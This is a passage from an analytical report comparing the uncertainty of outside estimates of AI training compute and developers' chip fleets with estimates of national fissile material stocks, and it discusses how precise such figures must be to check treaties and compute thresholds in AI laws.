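| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
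| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest Llama model appears twice, with and without two smaller Llama models in the data, and leaving them out raised its estimate by a factor of 1.8. With so few models of known compute, the curves depend heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

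Five of the seven estimates were too high. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 had the largest error, as one would expect if DeepSeek got better scores from its compute than other developers did. Estimates for a closed developer with better training methods would probably also be too high.

The tests also cover easier cases than the estimates that matter most. The tested models all come from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish enough for outsiders to calculate their compute, and the largest used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The benchmark estimate for GPT-4.5 is above that range. The cluster-based figure for GPT-4.5 falls within Epoch AI's interval, near the upper end, and if it is right, the benchmark estimate was too low by a factor of about four.

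Epoch AI recognizes some of these limits and didn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the computation they do while answering may raise their scores. It also excluded Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it had estimated this way, so improvements in training would probably have made the estimate too high.

### Chip fleets

Companies have begun to disclose more about their total computing capacity, often in units that outsiders must convert into chips. In 2025, Josh You told the publication Transformer that he estimated OpenAI had 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Epoch AI later used the company's disclosed figure of 0.6 gigawatts to calculate that it had 384,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 276,000 to 485,000.

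You's estimate looks 30% too high, but part of the difference may come from the units. Dividing 0.6 gigawatts among 500,000 GPUs gives 1,200 watts each. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts with its supporting equipment and an A100 about 930, so a fleet with roughly equal numbers of the two would match that average. Since an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, such a fleet would equal about 330,000 H100s. Both the GPU count and Epoch AI's interval could therefore be right.

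In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and in September it estimated 1.74 million. The estimates agree because both started from OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts, so they can't be tested against that figure.

The comparison for Meta is looser. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, with an interval of 658,000 to 1.05 million. Meta had forecast 600,000, which is below the whole interval. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's Nvidia chips alone is 603,000, so Meta may have left its AMD chips out of the forecast or bought more chips than it had planned.

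Epoch AI estimated on May 20, 2026, that xAI was using 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The best company figure comes from the registration statement that xAI's new parent, SpaceX, filed the same month. As Epoch AI quotes it, SpaceX put the two Colossus sites in Memphis at approximately 1.0 gigawatt as of March 31, 2026. SpaceX gave no figure for the end of 2025.

The power figure does allow a check on the chip counts. Epoch AI counts 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones at the first site. At the second, it counts 110,000 newer chips at the end of 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. With their supporting equipment, all these chips would draw about 0.83 gigawatts. Cooling and rounding could explain the remaining 17% of SpaceX's figure. Without the last 110,000 chips, the total would be only 0.58 gigawatts, so SpaceX's figure probably includes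 them. The check is only partly independent, because many of the chip counts also come from company statements.

Epoch AI's documentation now uses the registration statement and gives 635,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The central estimate is only slightly above the 620,000 in Epoch AI's earlier comparison of five developers. The top of the interval is higher because Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that some of the last 110,000 chips were already running.

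The document's financial pages were less useful. SpaceX reported that two expense lines for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.85 billion in 2025, but didn't say how much went to renting chips. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the increase could have paid for anywhere from zero to about 106,000 additional H100-equivalents for the full year.

A disclosure by Amazon gives some support to Epoch AI's September estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If these chips accounted for half of Anthropic's estimated total, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of them, which is believable for Amazon's largest outside Trainium customer. A considerably lower total would imply a smaller share, which would be equally believable.

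A recent contract can be used to check the conversion from spending to chips. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If they are Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Google is paying $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent. An analyst who knew only the payment and assumed a price of $2 an hour would have estimated 630,000, or 2.3 times as many. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, but that explains only part of the difference.

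Epoch AI's spending-based estimates for 2024 and 2025 may still be right, because prices were lower then and large customers had long contracts. But for 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's compute budget at $50 billion in testimony that Epoch AI cites. That would pay for an average of 2.9 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour, or 1.3 million at $4.50.

### What developers still disclose

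Developers publish less about their leading models than they once did. In 2020 OpenAI gave the chip-days for ImageGPT, but to estimate compute for later models, outsiders had to rely on a leak for GPT-4 and on price and speed for GPT-5. In Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, only Inflection-2 has a total taken directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI could calculate the total for another seven from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and eight have no figure.

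The list includes ten models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released in 2025. It has no estimate for five of them: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video model Veo 3. It has estimates for the other five (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3), but no later FLOP figure from the developer for any of them. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Estimates for newer models, such as the one of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, therefore rely on methods that have hardly been tested on comparable models.

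Open developers supply most of the disclosures used to check estimates, and their models may be easier to estimate. Because they describe their designs, an analyst has to guess only one or two numbers, as Epoch AI did for R1, instead of nearly all of them. Even so, the FLOP estimate for R1's first stage was wrong by a factor of 40 to 100. Estimates for closed reasoning models could typically be off by more than the factor of 2.2 found in the held-out tests, especially if reinforcement learning accounted for much of the training.

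Companies also choose which estimates to correct. DeepSeek and Anthropic both released figures showing that outsiders had estimated too much, and both had reasons to want that known, since cheap training is impressive and a model below 10²⁶ FLOP may attract less attention from regulators. A company whose compute outsiders had underestimated might prefer to say nothing. The known errors for individual models may therefore make outsiders look more prone to overestimating than they are.

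## Uncertainty ranges and sources of error side by side

Most published estimates of fissile stocks and chip fleets come with a range. Any such range can be converted to a range factor, which is the square root of the ratio of the high end to the low end. For example, the estimate for Russia's HEU is 672 ± 120 tonnes, or 552 to 792. The high end is 1.43 times the low end, so the range factor is 1.20.

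The table shows uncertainty ranges and sources of error side by side for the fissile material figures that accompany Kristensen and Korda's chapter and for Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that five developers used at the end of 2025. The last three rows show the confidence labels that Epoch AI attaches to individual models.

| Estimate | Stated range | Range factor |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, plutonium for weapons | 88 ± 8 tonnes | 1.10 |
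| SpaceXAI, chips | 551,000–700,000 H100-equivalents | 1.13 |
| Russia, HEU | 672 ± 120 tonnes | 1.20 |
| China, plutonium | 2.9 ± 0.6 tonnes | 1.23 |
| China, HEU | 14 ± 3 tonnes | 1.24 |
| OpenAI, chips | 1.25–2.19 million H100-equivalents | 1.32 |
| Pakistan, HEU | 5.5 ± 1.6 tonnes | 1.35 |
| Anthropic, chips | 0.84–1.72 million H100-equivalents | 1.43 |
| Google DeepMind, chips | 1.01–2.55 million H100-equivalents | 1.59 |
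| Meta Superintelligence Labs, chips | 0.61–1.64 million H100-equivalents | 1.64 |
| North Korea, HEU | 330–1,860 kilograms | 2.4 |
| One model's training compute, "Confident" | a third to 3 times | 3 |
| One model's training compute, "Likely" | a tenth to 10 times | 10 |
| One model's training compute, "Speculative" | 1/31 to 31 times | 31 |

Estimates of chip fleets are about as uncertain as estimates of fissile stocks. SpaceXAI's fleet has a narrower range than any of the HEU stocks, and even Meta's has a narrower range than North Korea's HEU. Estimates for a single undisclosed training run are much more uncertain. Applied to GPT-4, the "Speculative" label gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is about a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, and the high end is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

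### What the ranges mean

Epoch AI's ranges are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them. For chip fleets, Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the fleet, and repeats this many times. The interval contains the middle 90% of the results. The interval for OpenAI's fleet extends further below the median than above it, with the median 1.39 times the low end and the high end 1.25 times the median. This is largely because there is a small chance that OpenAI's power figure includes cooling, which would mean fewer chips.

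The distributions are based partly on judgment. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind used between 25% and 75% of Google's AI computing capacity and called this "a fairly unprincipled guess." Its evidence on how Meta divides its chips includes offhand remarks by industry analysts on a podcast. A 90% interval built from such inputs shows how unsure the estimator is, but nobody has enough later figures to check whether 90% of these intervals contain the true value.

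The confidence labels for individual models are coarser. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if the developer reported the figure or enough detail to calculate it without assumptions. An estimate also qualifies if it requires only a guess at utilization between 30% and 50%, which has a range factor of 1.3. More ambiguity, such as an unknown number format, can move an estimate to "Likely". "Speculative" estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for basic facts such as the number of chips and the training time.

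A factor of 3 is therefore far too wide for many of the models labeled "Confident". The label also covers a model's parameter count and the size of its training dataset, and it reflects whichever recorded value is least certain. A model could get a low-confidence label because its dataset is hard to measure, even if its training compute is known well. The labels are useful for sorting a database of thousands of models, but an analyst who needs the error for one model has to work it out from the inputs.

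IPFM gives no probability for its ± ranges and doesn't always set them the same way. For Russia, it estimated several errors and combined them. For the HEU of other states, IPFM assumed an uncertainty in its 2010 report of 20% for China and France, about 30% for Pakistan and about 40% for India.

The current ranges are still close to those percentages. SIPRI's estimate of Pakistan's HEU stock rose from 5.3 ± 1.5 tonnes in last year's table to 5.5 ± 1.6 in this year's, and its estimate for India rose from 5.7 ± 2.3 to 6.1 ± 2.4. The ranges appear to have grown because the stocks did, not because analysts became less certain.

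Analysts use the ± sign loosely, as estimates of China's plutonium stock show. *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks* (Zhang, 2011) estimated the stock at 1.8 ± 0.5 tonnes. *The History of Plutonium Production in China* (Zhang, 2017) gave that earlier estimate as 1.8 ± 0.7, and the 2011 SIPRI Yearbook printed ± 0.8.

Analysts also differ in which possibilities they include. Zhang's 2011 article put China's total plutonium production at 2 ± 0.5 tonnes, a range factor of 1.3. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* gave a range of 2 to 5 tonnes, a factor of 1.6, and attributed this to allowing for a considerably larger reactor at Guangyuan than Zhang thought China had built. Zhang's range was narrower partly because it excluded that possibility. A range that excludes a possibility covers the remaining error only if the analyst was right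 to exclude it. Zhang's later estimate of the stock fell outside all three versions of the earlier range.

If the ± signs mean one standard deviation, a common convention in science, about a third of true values would fall outside the stated ranges, and a 90% interval would be 1.64 times as wide. The range factor would rise from 1.20 to 1.35 for Russia's HEU, from 1.23 to 1.43 for China's plutonium and from 1.35 to 1.68 for Pakistan's HEU. Outside estimates of the size of OpenAI's fleet would then be about as uncertain as those of Russia's HEU stock.

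### How separate errors combine

Suppose an analyst estimates the compute of a closed training run from its hardware. The number of chips has a range factor of 1.5, the duration 1.5, the utilization 1.3 and the peak speed 2, because the analyst doesn't know the number format. If the errors are independent, the combined range factor F follows from:

ln F = √(0.405² + 0.405² + 0.262² + 0.693²) = 0.937

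F = 2.55

If all four errors are at their limits in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 5.85 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 2). Four independent errors would all be in the same direction about one time in eight, but they would very rarely all be at their limits.

The number format accounts for more than half of the sum under the square root. Knowing the format would reduce the combined factor from 2.55 to 1.88, while knowing the exact utilization would reduce it only to 2.46.

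The combined factor also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the chip count and the duration come from the same leak, both may be too high or both too low. Treating them as a single error of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, raises the combined factor to 3.0. Errors in the number format and the utilization can offset each other, as they did for DeepSeek-V3.

A similar calculation for an undeclared reactor might use uncertainty factors of 1.5 for its power, 1.3 for the share of full output, 1.2 for the plutonium yield and 1.1 for the years of operation. The combined factor is 1.7 if the errors are independent and 2.6 if they all go in the same direction. Power is the largest source of error, and knowing it exactly would reduce the combined factor for independent errors to 1.4.

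For Russia's plutonium, IPFM combined errors in tonnes instead of multiples, because it was adding up the output of many reactors:

| Source of error | Effect on total production |
|---|---|
| How quickly operators raised the reactors' power | ± 5 tonnes |
| The power the reactors finally reached, assumed accurate to 5% | ± 6 tonnes |
| How long each reactor took to start up | ± 0.3 tonnes |
| How long repairs took after accidents | ± 0.75 tonnes |

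The square root of the sum of the squared errors is 7.9 tonnes, which IPFM rounded to 8. If all four errors went the same way, the total would be 12 tonnes. The 6 tonnes in the second row is 5% of 120 tonnes, which is most of what the reactors ever made. IPFM therefore in effect assumed that its power figures for all the reactors were too high or too low together. This is a cautious assumption, because if the power errors of a dozen similar reactors were independent, they would combine to less than 2 tonnes.

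IPFM kept the same uncertainty of ± 8 tonnes after subtracting 17 tonnes for waste, weapon tests and other losses, although it knew these losses only roughly. For example, it based its estimate of the 7 tonnes lost in making weapon parts on American experience. But a 30% error in the 17 tonnes would raise the total uncertainty only from about 8 tonnes to just over 9.

Subtraction matters much more for Russia's HEU. IPFM estimated that Soviet plants had performed about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987, give or take 5%. About 136 million of that had gone into reactor fuel. The remaining 264 million SWU was uncertain by 22 million, or 8%, which corresponds to about 110 tonnes of HEU. IPFM allowed another 40 tonnes of error because it didn't know exactly how much uranium-235 the plants had left in their waste. With both errors combined, the estimate is 1,250 ± 120 tonnes, or about 10% either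 way.

Russia has since diluted 500 tonnes of HEU, but this did not reduce the uncertainty about how much the Soviet Union had produced, so the same 120 tonnes of uncertainty is now 18% of the stock. In a report on stocks at the end of 2014, the International Panel on Fissile Materials noted that the uncertainty in Russia's HEU was larger than the total holdings of all other states except the United States. That is still true, since those states together hold about 85 tonnes.

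The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind can be broken down in the same way. The range factor is 1.17 for the number of chips Google owns, 1.26 for the share of those chips in operation and 1.45 for DeepMind's share of the working chips. If the three are independent, they combine to 1.59, the same as the published range. An exact count of Google's chips would reduce the combined factor only to 1.55, whereas knowing DeepMind's share exactly would reduce it to 1.33.

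Epoch AI assumed that its errors for Google's Nvidia chips and for the chips Google designs itself were independent, but noted that a mistake about Google's total could affect both. If both counts were at the same end of their ranges, the range factor for Google's ownership would be 1.23 instead of 1.17. That would barely change the result for DeepMind, because the uncertainty about DeepMind's share is much larger.

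### Where the errors come from

Physics limits how much plutonium a reactor can make from a given amount of heat. Designs differ, and tritium production can reduce the yield, but an analyst can calculate both effects. Training has no comparable constant, because utilization depends on software, the network and the kind of training. For DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, utilization was about a tenth of what outsiders expected.

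A production reactor also runs for decades, so interruptions matter less than in a training run. IPFM reports that Soviet reactors had about 150 accidents in which fuel and the tubes around it overheated and melted. It assumed that repairs took an average of 4 to 10 days. An error of several days in that average would change the 145-tonne estimate by only about 0.75 tonnes. If a 90-day training run had a single unreported 10-day stoppage, the actual compute would be 11% below the estimate.

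The two fields differ most in what outsiders can't see, which for uranium enrichment may be an entire plant. The 2026 tables put the capacity of North Korea's plant at Yongbyon at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year and add that the country probably has at least one other. At the rate Lair and Lewis assumed, the 12,464 centrifuges they counted at Yongbyon and Kangson would perform about 50,000 SWU a year. A range based on one known plant can't properly account for others of unknown size.

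The leading AI developers' largest sites are much easier to find, and the main uncertainty is how the developers use the chips. Fleet estimates can therefore be fairly precise, while estimates of single runs are not. Suppose an analyst knows the size of a developer's fleet to within a factor of 1.32, but knows the share of its yearly capacity that went to one run only to within a factor of 4. The estimate of that run's compute is then uncertain by a factor of 4.1, which a perfect count of the chips would reduce only to 4.

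Some errors can go in only one direction, although a ± sign implies that they could go in either. The figure for Russia's HEU assumes that all production stopped in 1988. According to the notes to the 2026 tables, Russia has kept making HEU for reactors, so the figure may be too low. The figure for Pakistan's plutonium assumes that the country separates plutonium from the fuel of all four of its production reactors. The figure is too high if some of that fuel has not yet been processed.

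Deliberate deception is harder to include in a range. Epoch AI used a wider range for Anthropic's power because the figure came from a competitor, but IPFM's ranges for Russia make no allowance for secret reactors or enrichment plants. To deceive others about known plants, a state would have to falsify many documents. North Korea reportedly gave the United States 18,000 pages of reactor records in 2008, and IPFM thinks altering so many consistently would be very difficult. Companies publish far fewer records about training, so outsiders have less to check for contradictions.

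### What exactly the figures count

Two correct figures can differ because they count different things. The 2026 tables list American HEU in actual tonnes, whatever its enrichment, while IPFM expressed Soviet weapon production as 90% enriched uranium. Converting the 1996 American stock, which was of mixed enrichment, to an equivalent amount of 93% enriched uranium would lower its total by 10%.

India's HEU is for submarine reactors, and analysts believe it is enriched to between 30% and 45%. The estimate of 6.1 tonnes assumes 30%. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the same separative work would produce only about 3.9 tonnes at 45%. The stock could therefore be close to the low end of the published range of 3.7 to 8.5 tonnes even if the estimate of India's enrichment capacity is correct.

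The tables are meant to include only unirradiated HEU, but the 22 tonnes they list for Britain's weapon program, based on the government's declaration, may include used naval fuel. The declared stock hardly changed between 1998 and 2002, even though submarines were using up uranium-235, so IPFM suspected that the government was counting naval fuel at its original weight. It estimated that about 8 tonnes of the total had been in a reactor. If so, Britain has only about 14 tonnes of unirradiated HEU, and the figure in the tables is more than 50% too high.

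A policy decision can also change how a stock is categorized. The estimate of 88 tonnes for Russia's weapons plutonium excludes 25 tonnes that Russia had pledged not to use for military purposes. In October 2025 Russia enacted a law that may have ended that pledge. Including the 25 tonnes would raise the estimate to 113 tonnes. That increase is about three times the stated uncertainty of 8 tonnes, even though no plutonium would have been produced or moved.

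Bookkeeping mistakes can also be as large as the stated uncertainty. IPFM's 2025 update gives Russia 116.1 tonnes of plutonium that is not available for weapons, but the parts it lists add up to 106.1 tonnes, as in the SIPRI table. IPFM's world total of 430 tonnes for such plutonium fits the lower figure, so 116.1 is probably a mistake.

Both plutonium and chips can be held or used by someone other than their owner. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium but has only 8.6 tonnes at home, with the rest in France and Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic use large numbers of chips but own almost none. An accurate total by owner, location or user may therefore be the wrong figure for a particular question.

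For training compute, the main choice is which stages to include. Epoch AI's total for a model includes the compute of any pretrained model that the developer built on. DeepSeek-R1 was built on V3, whose pretraining took about 200 times as much compute as R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, if the answers in that stage averaged 10,000 tokens. Two correct figures for "training R1" could therefore differ by a factor of about 200 if one includes V3's pretraining and the other counts only that first stage.

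The choice of unit can also cause errors. An analyst who counts a multiply-and-add as one operation will get half of Epoch AI's figure. An analyst who estimates the compute of a 16-bit training run using the 8-bit speed on which the H100-equivalent is based, 1,979 trillion operations per second, will get twice the correct answer.

Fleet estimates also depend on whose chips are counted. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, but includes the chips Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for those chips. Epoch AI thinks this kind of choice could change the estimates by around 10 to 25%. For DeepMind, it relies on Google's statement that half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, but Google didn't make clear whether it meant half of the power, spending or computing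 speed.

### Estimates that share a source

Agreement between two estimates is reassuring only if they were made independently. The fissile material figures on IPFM's website and in the SIPRI Yearbook come from the same set of estimates. Their plutonium totals, 570 and 565 tonnes, differ only because they account differently for civilian plutonium that Japan doesn't own.

The figures for China have a similar history. The estimates in Zhang's 2011 article match those in IPFM's 2010 report, which SIPRI also used. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* later reexamined the question, but it based its estimate largely on information in Zhang's 2017 paper, so it can reveal mistakes in Zhang's reasoning but probably not in the underlying facts. It also reviews a 2013 estimate by Esin and Anichkina that used a very different method and got a very different result. This disagreement shows more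 about the real uncertainty than a comparison of two estimates that share data.

Most public figures for training compute lead back to Epoch AI, including those on Our World in Data and the *New York Times* estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Several of Epoch AI's fleet estimates also share inputs. The DeepMind and Meta estimates both start from Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips. The Anthropic estimate takes its mix of Nvidia chips from the OpenAI estimate, and its power figure comes from a leaked OpenAI memo.

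Several estimates also rely on SemiAnalysis. The usual figure for GPT-4 is based on its analysis of leaked data. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis on how Google and Meta divide their chips, and uses its survey of rental prices for the small part of Meta's fleet that may be rented. An error by SemiAnalysis could therefore skew several estimates that look separate in the same direction.

Averaging estimates reduces error less when they share a source. Averaging two independent estimates on a logarithmic scale, each with a range factor of 2, gives a factor of 1.63. If both estimates depend on one leak with a range factor of 1.8, and the rest of each estimate's error is independent, averaging reduces the factor only to 1.9. Averaging ten such estimates would still give a factor above 1.8, because averaging can't remove the error in the leak.

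Shared errors matter less when the aim is to compare two developers. Epoch AI uses the same figures for the power of Nvidia servers in its OpenAI and Anthropic estimates. If those figures are too low, both fleets are smaller than Epoch AI estimates, but OpenAI's lead over Anthropic changes much less. Outsiders can therefore sometimes be more confident about which fleet is larger than about the size of either.

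## How precise the estimates must be to check an agreement

How accurate an outside estimate must be depends on what the agreement limits. To check a ban on new production of fissile material, inspectors mainly need to know which plants exist and whether they are running. To check an agreement that eliminates nuclear weapons, they would have to account for nearly every kilogram of fissile material. Estimates used to check a limit on AI training can also be out of date within months, because the largest runs grow about fivefold a year.

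### Significant quantities

The IAEA measures missing material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much uranium-235.

Outside estimates of military stocks are far less precise than this. The table converts the uncertainties stated in the tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda's chapter, treating all HEU as 90% enriched.

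| Stock | Stated uncertainty | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, HEU | ± 120 tonnes | 4,300 |
| Russia, plutonium for weapons | ± 8 tonnes | 1,000 |
| China, HEU | ± 3 tonnes | 110 |
| China, plutonium | ± 0.6 tonnes | 75 |
| Pakistan, plutonium | ± 0.21 tonnes | 26 |
| Israel, plutonium | ± 0.1 tonnes | 12.5 |

Even inspectors with full access can't rely on measurement alone. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms could disappear without showing up in the accounts. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

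The problem is worst for the two largest arsenals, where an error of 1% is equivalent to hundreds of warheads, according to IPFM. One percent of American HEU is enough for about 290 warheads at 20 kilograms each. Graphite sampling might make it possible to estimate Russia's total plutonium production to within 1.4%, but that error would still amount to 2 tonnes, or about 250 significant quantities.

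### What outside estimates can test

The outside estimate of Russia's HEU stock runs from 552 to 792 tonnes. If Russia declared 450 tonnes, the discrepancy would need explaining. But declarations of 650 and 700 tonnes would both look plausible, so the estimate couldn't rule out a hidden reserve of 50 tonnes, or 1,800 significant quantities.

IPFM proposes that states publish their figures in stages. The first declaration could give only total plutonium and total HEU. The next would divide the material among warheads, naval reserves, excess military stocks, civilian stocks and spent fuel. Once a state had published production histories for each site, inspectors could compare them with physical evidence such as graphite and depleted uranium. Each stage would make a false total harder to maintain, because more figures would have to agree.

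Hiding a large reserve would take hundreds of people, any of whom could inform the outside world. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks agreements will have to rely partly on such whistleblowers. But in its 2009 report, the panel doubted that citizens would inform on their government for developing weapons that other states openly keep. Whistleblowing may therefore work best once all states have committed to disarmament.

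According to IPFM, officials who favor openness can also use rough estimates to argue that their country loses little by publishing a number that outsiders have already approximated.

A treaty that only banned new production for weapons would not require anyone to know the size of old stocks. Inspectors would have to monitor every enrichment and reprocessing plant and find any undeclared ones, like the hidden plant at Yongbyon. The 120-tonne uncertainty about Russia's stock would hardly matter.

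Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that a state already separating civilian plutonium could turn it into weapons within weeks. A state with only spent reactor fuel could build a crude reprocessing plant and recover the plutonium in six months to a year.

### Less official information from nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals, according to Kristensen and Korda. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It had provided official data on the two countries' deployed forces. In 2021, Britain announced that it would stop publishing its numbers of warheads and deployed missiles, and raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260.

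These figures were for weapons rather than fissile material, but analysts could compare them with their own estimates. The remaining comparisons are weaker. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while SIPRI estimated about 4,400. The two numbers differ by only about 4%, but both are outsiders' estimates.

Civilian plutonium reporting has gaps too. China is one of nine states that agreed to declare their civilian plutonium every year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* notes that as of March 2, 2026, China had not submitted its declarations for 2017 to 2024. Its last declaration gave 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016, which is about five significant quantities and a tiny fraction of the 379 tonnes that the reporting states declared for the end of 2024. China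 has only about 2.9 tonnes of military plutonium, so even a few hundred kilograms of unreported civilian material would matter for estimates of how much it could add to its arsenal.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk explains that both state laws count compute from later training as well as the original run.

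Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a first version of the state's law that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. That version also covered any model distilled from one above the threshold, meaning trained on its outputs. The final law has neither provision. It reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is much easier to check than compute.

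The law's $100 million cost test would probably have become outdated. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, cites an annual fall of about 1.35-fold in the price of computation. At that rate, the run would cost less than $100 million after a little over a year, and the law would no longer cover it.

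The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate their compute by the hardware method or by counting operations, and require them to treat all number formats equally. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgment. The margin is partly for estimates made before training has finished. The Commission scheduled enforcement with fines to begin on August 2, 2026.

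The rules on what to include can change the total by more than 30%. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, including samples they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if all the samples are the same length, the total for each token position is 100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260 operations per parameter. Counting only the training would give 60, less than a quarter of the total.

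Developers may leave failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers, out of the compute they report. They may also leave out the training of a larger model that they distilled into a smaller one. A capable distilled model could therefore be far below the threshold even if its compute is reported accurately.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask developers for both a hardware estimate and an operation count. The two usually differ by at most a factor of 2, so they treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. This test could catch a crude falsehood, but a developer that had used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported half that amount might escape notice. The false report would put the model below the European threshold, yet its error would be no larger than the normal difference between the two methods.

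Cloud companies could supply better evidence, because their billing records show how many connected chips a customer used and for how long. But a developer could split its work among several providers, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the European Union would need help from other governments to obtain many of the records.

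### Placing a model above or below a line

An outsider can confidently place a model above or below the threshold only if the estimate's whole range lies on one side of it. The table applies this test to several models, using an error factor of 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 3 for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and 5 for GPT-4.5. The factor of 5 is the upper end of the errors found in tests of the benchmark method.

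| Model | Range (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5–4.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Above | Probably below |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Uncertain |
| GPT-4.5, from benchmark scores | 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Above | Above |
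| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ | Above | Above |

The cluster-based estimate would put GPT-4.5 above the California threshold of 10²⁶, so whether that model exceeds the threshold depends on the estimation method. The uncertainty factor of 3 for Grok 4 may also be too small. With a factor of 10, its range would extend down to 5 × 10²⁵, and it would be unclear whether Grok 4 exceeds the threshold.

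GPT-6 Astra is easier to classify because OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were at least as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilization, they would have passed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within 29 days. Leading runs usually last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, so the model is almost certainly above the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to apply. Reaching it would take 100,000 H100s about 290 days, or the same number of GB200 chips about 116 days, so whether the model passed it would depend on details that OpenAI hasn't published.

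As training runs grow, the leading models move well above a fixed threshold and become easy to classify, but the number of models to classify also rises. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶ in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ at the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. More of the doubtful cases will come from smaller developers, about which outsiders often know less.

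Regulators could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, outsiders would have to estimate the compute used in both the run being checked and the largest run. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 4.7. A developer could also shift the threshold by publishing or withholding the size of its largest run.

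### Error compared with growth

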